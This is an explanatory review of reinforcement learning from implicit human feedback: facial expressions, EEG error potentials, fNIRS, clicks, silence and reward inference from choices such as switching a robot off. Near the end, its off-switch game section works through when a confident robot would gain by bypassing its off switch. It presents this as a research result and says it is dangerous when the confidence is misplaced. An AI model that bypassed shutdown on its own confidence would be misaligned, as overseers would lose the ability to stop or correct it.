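# Inferring what people want, and guiding exploration, from implicit feedback

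## What is implicit feedback, and what are its three uses?

Implicit feedback is information about what a person wants that comes from reactions or behaviour they did not intend as instruction. Suppose a delivery robot takes the shorter of two paths to a gate, across wet ground, and someone waiting for the parcel sees this through a window and frowns. The person is not trying to teach the robot and may not know it has a camera, but the frown is still evidence that they dislike something about the route. Explicit feedback is a rating, comparison, demonstration or instruction that a person gives on purpose to teach or evaluate the system. Researchers have tried to train robots, recommender systems and language models on many kinds of implicit feedback, including frowns, clicks and electrical activity in the brain.

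### Some reinforcement learning vocabulary

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a system learns by trial and error to earn numerical rewards. A state is the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands and which paths are wet. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as turning left at the fork. The system learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in each state and may involve chance. The reward function gives a number to each state, action or outcome, and the system tries to make the total large over time, usually with a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. The states, the actions, the reward function, the discount and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process.

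Suppose the robot's designers set a reward of −1 for every step to make it hurry. The wet path takes 8 steps and the dry path 12. The action value is the total reward expected from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. At the fork, without discounting, it is −8 for the wet path and −12 for the dry one. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) writes this as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the action value and V is its average under the policy. If the robot's policy takes each path half the time, the average is −10 and the wet path has an advantage of +2, so the robot chose well according to its reward function.

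The person at the window has different numbers. Suppose they also count each step as −1, but mind the wet crossing as much as ten extra steps. Then the wet path is worth −18, the dry path is still worth −12, and the wet path's advantage is −3. A person's utility function describes how much they want each outcome, and researchers model it as a hidden reward function in tasks that unfold step by step. The frown is only weak evidence about this person's numbers, which nobody has written down, because it could be a response to the puddle under the wheels at that moment (reward), to how the whole trip is likely to go (action value), or to the fact that a better path was available (advantage).

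Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, to learn from the results. A robot that has only ever crossed the wet ground, for example, has no data on how long the dry path takes. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour, assuming the behaviour roughly serves it. If the person always walks the dry way round, we would infer that they mind wet ground more than four extra steps. However, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. The person may avoid wet ground to keep their shoes dry, which is no reason for a wheeled robot to avoid it.

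### What counts as implicit feedback

Some researchers reserve the term "implicit feedback" for natural reactions such as the frown. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses it for facial expressions, tone of voice, gestures and other body language "not aimed at explicit communication", and mentions people who scowl at robot vacuums and scold automatic doors. Such reactions depend to some extent on what the machine does. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task* (2016), people smiled and nodded when a robot behaved correctly, and frowned or looked away when it made mistakes. However, some participants were far more expressive than others, and some reactions did not match what the robot had done.

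People also give implicit feedback while using a product for their own purposes, such as by clicking on something, making a purchase or abandoning a video after two seconds. This fits Kaufmann and colleagues' definition, which includes any information people convey as a side effect of actions with other purposes. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey of agents built on language models, similarly defines implicit feedback as what the agent infers from watching user actions. For chatbots, implicit feedback includes users copying an answer into a document or rewriting it.

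Feedback can also come from signals in the body. An error-related potential (ErrP) is a brain response, measurable at the scalp, that occurs when a person notices an error. Poole and Lee describe a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive one at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, use a slower signal, the change in blood flow in the front of the brain, recorded while people watched or steered a simulated robot. They treat brain signals as a kind of implicit feedback, whereas Poole and Lee reserve "implicit" for social cues and put biological signals in a separate category, "intrinsic feedback".

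Usage is even less consistent in recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show. *GISTBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand users' interests, classifies likes and clicks as explicit, and only viewing time and quick skips as implicit. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) classifies clicks, likes, viewing and skips as implicit and reserves "explicit" for questionnaire answers. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) treats likes as explicit and clicks as implicit. Readers comparing results across this literature have to check how each paper classifies these actions.

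### Why intention matters more than the sensor

Feedback is explicit or implicit depending on whether the person means to teach, not on whether it is recorded by buttons, cameras or electrodes. Several studies before Cui and colleagues' also trained systems on facial expressions, but the experimenters had asked participants to teach with their faces, which makes a smile as deliberate as a thumbs-up. Cui and colleagues told their participants only that their "reactions are being recorded for research purposes". Kaufmann and colleagues class an emergency stop as implicit, even though it is a button press, because the person presses it to halt the robot and any lesson for the robot is a by-product.

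Brain signals divide the same way. *Rethinking Brain–Computer Interfaces for Soft Robotic Systems* separates active interfaces, which rely on brain activity the user produces voluntarily, from passive ones, which infer a person's state without any command. In an example from *Errors and Action Monitoring*, someone instructs a wheelchair to turn right by imagining moving their right hand. An ErrP is passive because the user does not produce it voluntarily.

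However, people can be aware that they are giving feedback without intending to give it. In Alan Dix's account of *incidental interaction*, people may know that their actions have a side effect on a machine, as long as that isn't why they act. Someone who corrects a chatbot's draft because the letter has to go out today gives implicit feedback, even if they know that the company keeps the logs. If they type the same correction so that the chatbot will do better next time, the feedback is explicit.

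Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, draw the line differently. They treat intent and form of expression as separate dimensions, and their formal definition of "implicit" depends on processing. A slider position is explicit because the system can use the value directly, whereas anything that needs a statistical model to interpret it is implicit. Telling a household robot that its work was unsatisfactory then counts as implicit, although the speaker plainly meant it as an evaluation. This division is sensible for an engineer who has to build the interpreter, but it is less helpful for deciding what the signal is evidence of. A teacher, for example, chooses signals for their effect on the learner. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, cite earlier findings that human teachers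 praise more than they punish and stop praising once the machine seems to have learned the task, so a drop in praise from such a teacher is not a sign of displeasure. It is less clear how much a system loses by mistaking the intention. Kaufmann and colleagues report one study in which treating people who were teaching as if they were not could still lead to better inference of their reward function.

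### The meaning of silence

Silence is the hardest case to classify. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, use "implicit feedback" to mean a lack of response from a person training a virtual agent. Their example is a dog trainer who gives treats and almost never punishes, so a withheld treat means "wrong", but if a trainer only punishes, no response means "right". In two of their online studies, trainers rewarded correct actions and mostly ignored wrong ones in 125 training sessions, responded to both in 93, mainly punished in 6 and rarely responded in 3.

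The meaning of silence therefore depends on the person's habits. Suppose a trainer never misjudges an action, and stays silent after 10% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones. If right and wrong actions are equally likely, an action followed by silence is 90% likely to be wrong. If the trainer instead stays silent after 10% of both, silence gives no information about whether the action was right.

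Silence is also common. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers judge moves in the video game *Pac-Man*, and on average the volunteers were silent about 30% of the time. What they believed about their silence also affected how well the learners played. On one of the two game boards, learners averaged 413 points using critiques from people who had been told nothing about silence, 410 when people had been told it would count as criticism, and 371 when people had been told it would count as approval. Learners with no teacher averaged 354. These volunteers knew they were teaching. When someone merely lives or works near a machine, their silence may mean that they are content or that they weren't watching.

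### What the signals offer and what they cost

The main attraction of implicit feedback is that people react to machines whether or not anything learns from their reactions, so Cui and colleagues argue that using them places no extra burden on the person. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) objects that explicit feedback, such as button presses, annotations and comparisons, demands concentration and interrupts the interaction, which is a serious drawback when a robot acts many times a minute. Santaniello and colleagues add that speech and demonstrations can shut out people with motor or speech impairments, whom brain signals might serve better. For online products, the advantage is mostly quantity, since few users rate anything but all of them leave logs.

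Logged behavior is an ambiguous sign of what people want. A click may be an accident and a purchase may be a gift, as *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* notes, and someone who never chose an item may never have seen it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express this ambiguity as Y = Y* × T, where Y is 1 if a user copies a chatbot's answer, Y* is 1 if the user liked it, and T is 1 if the user was disposed to act on liking it. If the user copied the answer, both Y* and T were 1, but if not, either or both could have been 0. T also varies with the situation, since people copy factual answers they like but seldom copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

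Facial expressions are also hard to interpret. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that it can come some time after an event or in anticipation of it. A person may also be frowning at something unrelated, such as their phone. Errors in reading these signals affect what the machine learns. Santaniello and colleagues' brain-signal decoder improved a robot's learning, but when they deliberately corrupted its output, the improvement shrank towards zero as the corruption increased. Although implicit feedback takes no effort to give, Cui and colleagues warn that the same techniques could be used to read people's reactions to political messages or advertisements without their consent, in order to infer their beliefs or make the messages more persuasive.

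### The formal problem and the three uses

Cui and colleagues gave the general task a name, learning from implicit human feedback, and a precise form. They start from an ordinary Markov decision process and move the reward function inside a person. The states, actions and transition probabilities stay as they were. The reward function becomes Rᴴ, belonging to a human H, and the system never sees its values. What it does see is a stream of observations x, such as video frames of a face, which need not arrive in step with its actions. An observation function Ξ links the two:

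Ξ(x | trajectory, Rᴴ) = the probability of observing x, given what the system has done and what the person wants.

The system's goal is to collect as much of Rᴴ as possible. In the example, Rᴴ contains the ten-step penalty for wet ground, and Ξ determines how likely people with and without that penalty are to frown when the wheels reach the water. The more these two probabilities differ, the more informative the frown is. The set-up resembles a known kind of problem in which part of the state is hidden, except that here the reward function is hidden.

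Ξ has to account for delay, distraction and silence, so Cui and colleagues let the state include facts about the person as well as the task. They assume that Rᴴ stays fixed, while reactions may change as the person's understanding of the task and the robot changes. Someone who has watched the robot cross the wet ground thirty times may stop frowning but still mind it just as much, and a system with too simple a model of reactions would treat their resignation as approval.

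Nobody knows Ξ in advance, so a system needs a way to infer an evaluation from a reaction. Cui and colleagues train a reaction mapping, a function that takes a person's reaction and outputs an evaluation such as reward, action value or advantage. They tried it on recordings of faces, and they distinguish three uses for it.

One use is to improve the policy directly. The system counts the frown against the action that preceded it, so the robot becomes less likely to take the wet path at that fork. The system doesn't need to represent why the person frowned.

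Another use is to guide exploration. The frown makes the robot try the dry path next time, but the task's own reward still determines which path is better. If that reward is −1 per step, the robot would learn that the dry path is four steps longer and go back to the wet one. Loftin and colleagues describe earlier work in which human feedback sped up learning this way, without changing the task's reward or the best policy.

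The last use is to infer the reward function that describes the person's utility. The system looks for the wants that would best explain the frown, then plans to satisfy them. If it infers that the person dislikes wet ground, it can avoid puddles even on a street where nobody has frowned at it. But if that inference is wrong and the frown was about the phone, the system will take needless detours there too.

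## How is a facial expression or brain signal turned into an evaluation?

To train a reaction mapping, researchers need examples of reactions paired with the evaluation behind each one. A frown is easy to film, but the evaluation behind it depends on the person's hidden reward function. In the first stage of EMPATHIC, their framework for learning from implicit feedback, Cui and colleagues therefore give people a reason to want something the researchers can already measure. They pay observers according to how much a machine earns, and film their faces as they watch it. If the payment works as intended, observers like whatever the task rewards, so the task's scores can serve as labels for their reactions.

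### Giving observers a stake

In the game *Robotaxi*, a small bus drives around an 8-by-8 grid. It earns 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and loses 5 for hitting a parked car. All other moves score 0. The 17 observers, most of them computer science students, each started with $12 in poker chips and spent $4 to lease a bus for each of three sessions. The researchers added or removed a $1 chip for every point the bus earned or lost, and exchanged the remaining chips for a gift card at the end. Observers drove the bus once for practice. Before each session they picked a vehicle, which the researchers hoped would make them care more about the result. Observers did not know that their choice changed only the vehicle's appearance.

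People would have had little reason to frown at a bus that drove perfectly, so the researchers programmed it to choose at random, after each pickup or crash, whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. At every step, it also had a 10% chance of choosing again. The researchers expected people to react more when the bus seemed to have a plan and then abandoned it.

### From video to a predicted reward

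The camera recorded 30 frames a second. For each frame, an existing program called OpenFace measured head position and the activity of facial action units, which are standard components of expression such as a raised brow or a tightened lip. Cui and colleagues detected nods and shakes by tracking how quickly the head moved back and forth. They then merged neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each measurement, which shortens the input without losing a brief twitch.

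A neural network takes a run of these merged frames and outputs three probabilities, one for each kind of event (+6, −1 or −5). Training adjusts the network until its probabilities match what happened to the bus. Because 17 people provide little data, the researchers penalised the network more for confusing a good event with a bad one than for confusing the two bad ones. For the same reason, they also trained it to predict gestures, such as pouts and eye-rolls, that two of the researchers had marked by hand in the videos.

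The network receives no information about the grid or the bus's moves. If it did, it could learn that touching a parked car means −5 and ignore the face, which would make it useless in any task without parked cars. A network that uses only the face can at least be tried on other tasks, but it cannot use the situation to interpret an ambiguous expression. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures in the videos but were not strongly associated with either good or bad events, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise. Frowns and nods were more informative. Observers reacted very similarly to the two kinds of crash, so single gestures revealed little about whether an observer had just lost one dollar or five.

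### Which moment is the person reacting to?

A reaction does not show which event caused it. In *Robotaxi*, reactions tended to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. People could see the bus heading for a parked car and wince before it got there. Frowns and nods most often began about 1.5 seconds after the event.

Cui and colleagues dealt with this by giving the network a window of frames around each event and trying windows of different lengths. The best window started at the event and continued for twelve merged frames, so it left out reactions made in anticipation. It also delayed every evaluation by a fixed amount, since the network had to wait for the face to respond.

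Timing also limited what the network could learn to predict. Cui and colleagues trained networks to predict action values, advantages and whether each move was the best available. On held-out data, none did better than always predicting the average. The researchers suspect that neighbouring moves are too close together. If the bus makes a bad turn and then a good one, the two windows contain nearly the same frames but have different labels. Pickups and crashes are easier to predict because uneventful moves usually separate them. Their network could therefore detect that something good or bad had happened, but they could not train it to identify the decision responsible.

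### How well does the mapping work?

Before relying on a network, the six authors tested whether they could read the faces themselves. Each watched one episode from each of the 17 observers, with coloured masks hiding what the objects were, and tried to rank the three object types by reward. They scored the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of object pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing averages 0. The authors averaged 0.209, or about 60% of pairs right. The best of them scored 0.569, or about 78%, and one did worse than guessing. Only the best score was statistically significant after correcting for six tests. That suggests the faces contained enough information to rank the objects, but that most people could not extract it reliably.

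The researchers tested the network on one episode per observer that they had kept out of training. They combined its predictions over each episode into a single most probable ranking, and these rankings were significantly better than guessing (p = 0.0024, or p = 0.0207 for a version trained without the gesture markings). However, the network had trained on other episodes from the same 17 people, so this result gives little evidence of how well it would work on strangers. Cui and colleagues also ran the mapping live with ten new observers, to infer how those observers ranked the objects.

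In a test on a different task, 14 of the observers watched a real robot arm sort objects into a recycling bin. They earned $2 for each can it recycled and lost $1 for anything else. The arm received a new motor command every 25 milliseconds, but people presumably react to whole movements, such as reaching for the wrong bottle, so the researchers averaged the network's output over each sequence of movements to get one positivity score. They also reduced the output to good or bad, because the rewards were no longer +6, −1 and −5.

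Pooling the scores across observers gave a ranking of eight sequences that had a correlation of 0.70 with the ranking by earnings (p = 0.034). The three highest-scoring sequences all involved cans, although another can sequence came sixth. The correlation is encouraging for a network trained on the faces of people watching a cartoon bus, but eight sequences is a small test. The scores also averaged many people's reactions, while a robot in someone's kitchen would usually have only one face to read.

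### Faces that people know are being read

A much larger study shows how much the result depends on expressiveness. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) filmed visitors to an Amsterdam science museum training a computer player of *Infinite Mario* by pressing buttons for good and bad behaviour. They analysed data from 498 of the 561 people they recruited. They told some visitors that their facial expressions would help to train the player, although only the buttons did. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard comparing their player with those of their family or friends.

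The researchers then trained a network to predict whether each button press was positive or negative from two seconds of video around it. They tested it on people who were not in the training data. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| What visitors experienced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither instruction nor leaderboard | 66% |
| Told that expressions would train the player | 70% |
| Leaderboard only | 73% |
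| Both | 78% |

People's faces are easier to read when they know a machine is reading them, so results from posed expressions overstate what a system could learn from natural ones. The leaderboard also raised accuracy, even though it didn't ask people to pose, probably because they cared more about winning. Even the 66% is a generous estimate for implicit feedback, because all these visitors were deliberately judging the player and each button press marked when to examine the face. Li and colleagues also replayed saved training sessions with the network's predictions in place of the button presses, so no player learned from faces live.

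### Decoding error-related potentials

Brain responses to errors are faster than facial expressions and more consistent in their timing. Researchers record them with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp. A single response, called an error-related potential, is weak compared with the signals from other brain activity, blinks and muscle movements, so a decoder has to learn its shape from hundreds of examples.

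Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, collected these examples by having people watch a simulated robot move at random towards a goal among obstacles. A shortest-path program worked out the best move at each step, and the researchers labelled every other move an error. They took the 0.8 seconds of EEG after each move, filtered out very slow and very fast fluctuations, and trained a network to tell responses to errors from responses to correct moves. The robot moved only once every 1.5 seconds, so that the response to one move would be over before the next. Slowing the robot down solves the timing problem, but this would be harder to apply to an arm in continuous motion, where nobody can say exactly when a mistake begins.

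Akinola and colleagues then had seven people watch the robot while it learned from their decoded brain signals, after about 20 minutes of calibration each. The signals were used to train a rough policy in 25 minutes, and that policy guided the robot's early attempts at learning from the task's own reward. This helped for the five people whose decoders were right 60% to 67% of the time, but not for the other two, whose decoders were right 56% and 57% of the time. Simulated feedback had produced a similar pattern, with a benefit at 60% accuracy and above. This is one of the few studies here in which people's brains responded to the robot that was learning from them.

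Even decoders this poor can help when their labels are combined over repeated moves. Suppose a robot makes the wrong move 20% of the time, and a decoder classifies 65% of wrong moves and 65% of right moves correctly. In 100 moves, it labels 13 of the 20 wrong moves as wrong, but also 28 of the 80 right moves, so about two thirds of its "wrong" labels are false. But if the robot makes the same move in the same place eleven times, and the decoder's mistakes are independent, a majority vote of the eleven labels is correct about 85% of the time. This calculation doesn't hold if the mistakes are not independent, for example because the observer consistently misjudges that move.

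Calibration is also circular, because researchers have to know which moves are errors to train a decoder, and if they know that for the task at hand, they have little need for brain signals. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, addressed this by training a decoder on one game and using it on another. Five people watched a computer play three simple games: moving a cursor to a target, catching a falling egg and finding the way through a maze. The researchers measured each decoder by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen error a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct move, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the maze, a decoder trained on the maze itself scored 0.89, one trained on the egg game 0.81, and one trained on the cursor game 0.69. Transfer worked, but how well depended on the training game,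 and all three were small grid games with one move every 1.5 seconds.

Xu and colleagues used the decoded errors to build an extra reward for a player learning the maze. In their preferred version, people watched 20 recorded attempts before learning began and gave no feedback after that. The player learned 2.25 times as fast as one without human feedback. This version also used about 76% fewer brain responses than one that used human feedback after every move, averaging roughly 506 instead of 2,070. People probably didn't supply 2,070 separate responses, though. Each session lasted under 15 minutes, enough for at most 600 moves, so the version that needed 2,070 responses must have reused recordings or relied on extra sessions.

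They also argued that brain signals work better than deliberate labelling. Online workers asked to press a key after each move in the maze correctly marked only 53% of errors when moves came every 1.5 seconds, and 22% when they came every half second. These figures exclude workers who responded to fewer than half the moves. But the comparison is between paid online workers and laboratory volunteers wearing electrodes, who may have been concentrating harder.

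### Robot arms trained on replayed brain signals

In 2025, researchers at Korea University moved from grid games to simulated robot arms. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, an arm had to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. With a reward only for success and penalties for collisions, its success rate late in training was 0.00. When the researchers added a reward of 1 − p at each step, where p is the decoded probability of an error, the rate was 0.39. With a hand-designed reward for staying close to a good path, it was 0.54.

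The brain signals, however, came from a public dataset of EEG recorded in an earlier experiment, in which twelve people watched a real robot. The researchers replayed these recordings while the simulated arm learned, so the twelve people never saw the arm. A replayed response can give the arm information about its own mistakes only if something else matches the response to a mistake the arm has just made. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) used the same dataset for a similar task. It describes streaming the recordings in sequence but not how they were matched to the arm's actions. Without that information, it is hard to say what human judgement contributed to either result.

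Kim and colleagues also varied how much the brain signal counted. They multiplied 0.5 − p by a weight and added the result to the arm's reward from the task itself.

| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
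| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

The paper concludes that moderate weights help and that a weight of 0.5 amplifies decoding errors and makes the arm too cautious. That is plausible, but the spreads are larger than the differences between rows. If the spreads are standard deviations, 0.45 is close to the maximum of about 0.48 possible for a success rate averaging 0.37, so most evaluations ended near total success or total failure. A few lucky runs could change the order of the rows. The paper also credits small and moderate weights with reducing collisions, but the table shows more collisions at 0.1 and 0.2 than with no brain signal.

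In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis on the pick-and-place arm, Kim (2025) tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest did best. One possible reason for the disagreement is the formula. With 1 − p, an action that the decoder is sure was wrong earns nothing, while with 0.5 − p it lowers the arm's reward by half a point before weighting. Nobody can yet recommend a weight for a new task without trying several.

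### Predicting the brain's response from the road ahead

Having someone wear electrodes whenever a machine learns is impractical. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a network to predict the brain response from what the person could see. The researchers recorded EEG from people driving in a virtual-reality simulator behind a car that braked without warning, and analysed data from 20 of them. The network used simplified images of the road to predict whether the driver's brain response would be strong or weak, and was right 82% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

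A simulated car then learned to drive with no person present. It lost reward for collisions and for standing still, and up to one more point at each moment when the network predicted a strong brain response. In the braking scenario it reached an average driving score of 79 out of 100, compared with 16 for the same learning method without the brain-based penalty. A car trained on 2,000 comparisons between video clips, which took three people about ten hours to label, scored 66. When turning left across traffic, the brain-based method scored 57, the same method without the penalty scored 45, and the car trained on comparisons scored 49. Each score is an average over five training runs, and the spreads in the braking scenario were again wide (±31 for the brain-based method).

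The response in this study was a P3, a peak 300 to 500 milliseconds after something surprising or demanding. It is a related signal but does not specifically indicate that someone has noticed an error. The drivers were reacting to another car while driving, not judging a machine. The researchers decided that a situation producing a strong P3 should count against the car. This works when surprises are mostly dangerous, but a pleasant view might surprise a driver just as much. Zhuang and colleagues did not compare their network with an ordinary hazard detector trained on the same images without brain data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on the brain data. They also note that the network is specific to the scenario it was trained on.

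### Slower signals from blood flow

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the signal lags behind events by five to seven seconds. If a robot acts once a second, it takes several more actions before the response to the first one appears.

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game *Flappy Bird*. When people only watched, the machine started each attempt well, then at some point began to fail and kept failing until the end. This suits a slow signal, because a window of several seconds usually contains one kind of performance. Their decoders reached an average F1 score of 67% in separating good performance from bad, and 46%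 in separating good, mediocre and very bad. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases that are detected. Decoders transferred poorly between people, but fine-tuning them on a small amount of a new person's data raised the two scores by 17% and 41%.

Santaniello and colleagues used recordings like these from 21 people in the offline robot study where they corrupted the decoder's output. The robot learned from the recorded episodes and then continued on its own, so it never received a reaction to its own behaviour. A comparison robot learned from the same episodes without the brain signal. Adding the decoded evaluation to the robot's estimates of action value sped up learning, but adding it to the reward made little or no difference. This is a reason for caution about the arm studies that relied on reward alone. The signal helped most at the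 very start of training and not at all once the robot succeeded in well over 20% of attempts.

In both fNIRS studies, the labels recorded how close an action was to what a well-trained policy would do, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they agreed. A decoder trained on these labels can learn to recognise the mental state of someone watching a robot fail, but it has no examples of someone who dislikes how a successful robot does its task. The person who minds the delivery robot crossing wet ground is such a case, because the robot chose well according to its designers' reward function. EMPATHIC deals with this problem better because payment gives observers a reason to care about the score, though they may still care about other things.

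### The observers were paying attention

These experiments also selected for people who were watching closely. Zhuang and colleagues recruited 32 drivers and excluded 12 for motion sickness or insufficient engagement, then discarded trials in which eye-tracking showed the driver was not looking at the car ahead. Li and colleagues excluded 31 people from their facial analysis for reasons such as talking, chewing gum or covering their faces. Two of Akinola and colleagues' decoders failed, and they suggest those participants may not have been engaged enough to produce a clear response.

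Such exclusions are reasonable in a first test of whether reactions contain any information, and the better-controlled studies show that they do. But people at home talk, chew and look away. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their observers sat in an isolated room, focused on the machine, and that a system in everyday use would first have to work out whether a reaction was related to it.

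## How can a person's utility function be inferred from reactions and choices?

The usual way to infer a person's utility function from their behaviour is to consider several they might have, work out how likely the behaviour would be under each, and shift belief towards those that make it likely. The difficult part is deciding how likely someone with particular wants would be to frown, reach for a switch or push a robot's arm.

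*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of behaviour as choices among options, even if the person never thought of them as choices. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so switching it off is evidence about what they want.

### From a choice to a belief

The robot starts by identifying the options the person had. It then maps each option to an outcome, because a utility function gives values to things a robot might do, and pressing a button has no value of its own. Next, it assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose options with better outcomes:

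P(c* | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))), summed over every option c in C

Here C is the set of options, c* is the one the person chose, and r is one of the utility functions they might have. ψ(c) is the course of events that follows from option c, and r(ψ(c)) is how much the person would want those events if r were their utility function. If an option could lead to several courses of events, the robot uses their average value. β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best one.

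The last step is Bayes' rule:

P(r | c*) = P(c* | r) · P(r) / Z

P(r) is the robot's belief in r before the choice, and P(r | c*) is its belief afterwards. Z is the sum of P(c* | r) · P(r) over all the utility functions under consideration, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

The exponential formula is called Boltzmann-rational choice, and economists and psychologists also use it. Jeon and colleagues justify it with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best available by ε on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the Boltzmann formula is the one that assumes nothing further, in the sense of having the highest entropy. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. This is a reason to use the formula when nothing else is known about how someone chooses, but it does not show that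 people's mistakes follow this pattern.

### Switching a robot off

Suppose the delivery robot is about to cross the wet ground, and the person waiting for the parcel can either switch it off or leave it running. The robot considers two utility functions. Under A, the person minds wet ground and the robot's plan is worth −2. Under B, they don't mind it and the plan is worth +1. Stopping is worth 0 under both. The robot has no reason to favour either function, so it gives each a probability of 0.5 before the person switches it off.

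With β = 1, the calculation is:

- P(off | A) = exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−2)) = 1 / 1.135 = 0.88
- P(off | B) = exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1)) = 1 / 3.718 = 0.27
- P(A | off) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.77

The robot now thinks it more than three times as likely that the person minds wet ground as that they don't. If it assumes a less reliable person, it learns less from the same event:

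| | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of switching off under A | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Probability of switching off under B | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Belief in A if the person switches it off | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Belief in A if the person leaves it running | 0.14 | 0.42 |

Leaving the robot running is therefore evidence too, but only if the person was watching and could reach the switch. If they were on the phone in another room, they had only one option, and the robot should still assign A a probability of 0.5. The robot doesn't observe which options the person had, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may infer the wrong utility function if it assumes the wrong ones.

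People usually switch a robot off partway through its journey. Jeon and colleagues map "off" to everything the robot has done so far, followed by standing still for the remaining time, and inaction to the whole planned journey. Both include the part already completed, so it cancels out of the formula. A switch-off therefore counts as evidence about what the robot was going to do next, even if the person was annoyed about something it had just done.

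### When it pays to leave the switch working

The idea of treating a switch-off as evidence comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines when a robot would have a reason to let people switch it off. The robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It can go ahead with a plan and bypass the switch, announce the plan and wait for the person to decide, or switch itself off.

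With the numbers above, going ahead is worth −0.5 on average to the robot, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is worth +0.5, because the plan is good half the time and the person stops it otherwise. Waiting is worth +0.25 if the person chooses with β = 1. At β = 0.2 it is worth −0.13, because the person lets too many bad plans through, and the robot would do better to switch itself off without asking.

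A confident robot can have a reason to bypass the off switch. Suppose it gives B a probability of 0.95. Going ahead is now worth 0.85 on average, but waiting for a person with β = 1 is worth only 0.68, because they would often stop a good plan by mistake. Bypassing the switch may be right in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. But it would be dangerous if the robot's confidence were misplaced.

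Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the plan's value, waiting is optimal only with a perfectly rational person. (Their β scale is reversed, with 0 meaning perfectly rational.) *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a person who first communicates some preferences, from which the robot estimates their utility. If the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. A little uncertainty may not be enough, as the example of the robot that was 95% sure of B shows.

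### Pushing a robot's arm

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) argues that people often push a robot because it is doing the task wrongly, so each push is an observation of an objective that only the person knows. Someone who pushes a robot arm just to save their coffee, for example, is giving implicit feedback. Engineers have usually treated a push as a disturbance. The paper describes robots built this way, which respond safely while someone pushes them and then go back to their original behaviour when the person lets go.

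In Jeon and colleagues' version, the options are all the ways the person could have displaced the arm at that moment. To find the outcome of each one, the robot bends its planned path to pass through the displaced position:

ψ(Δq) = ξ + A⁻¹Δq

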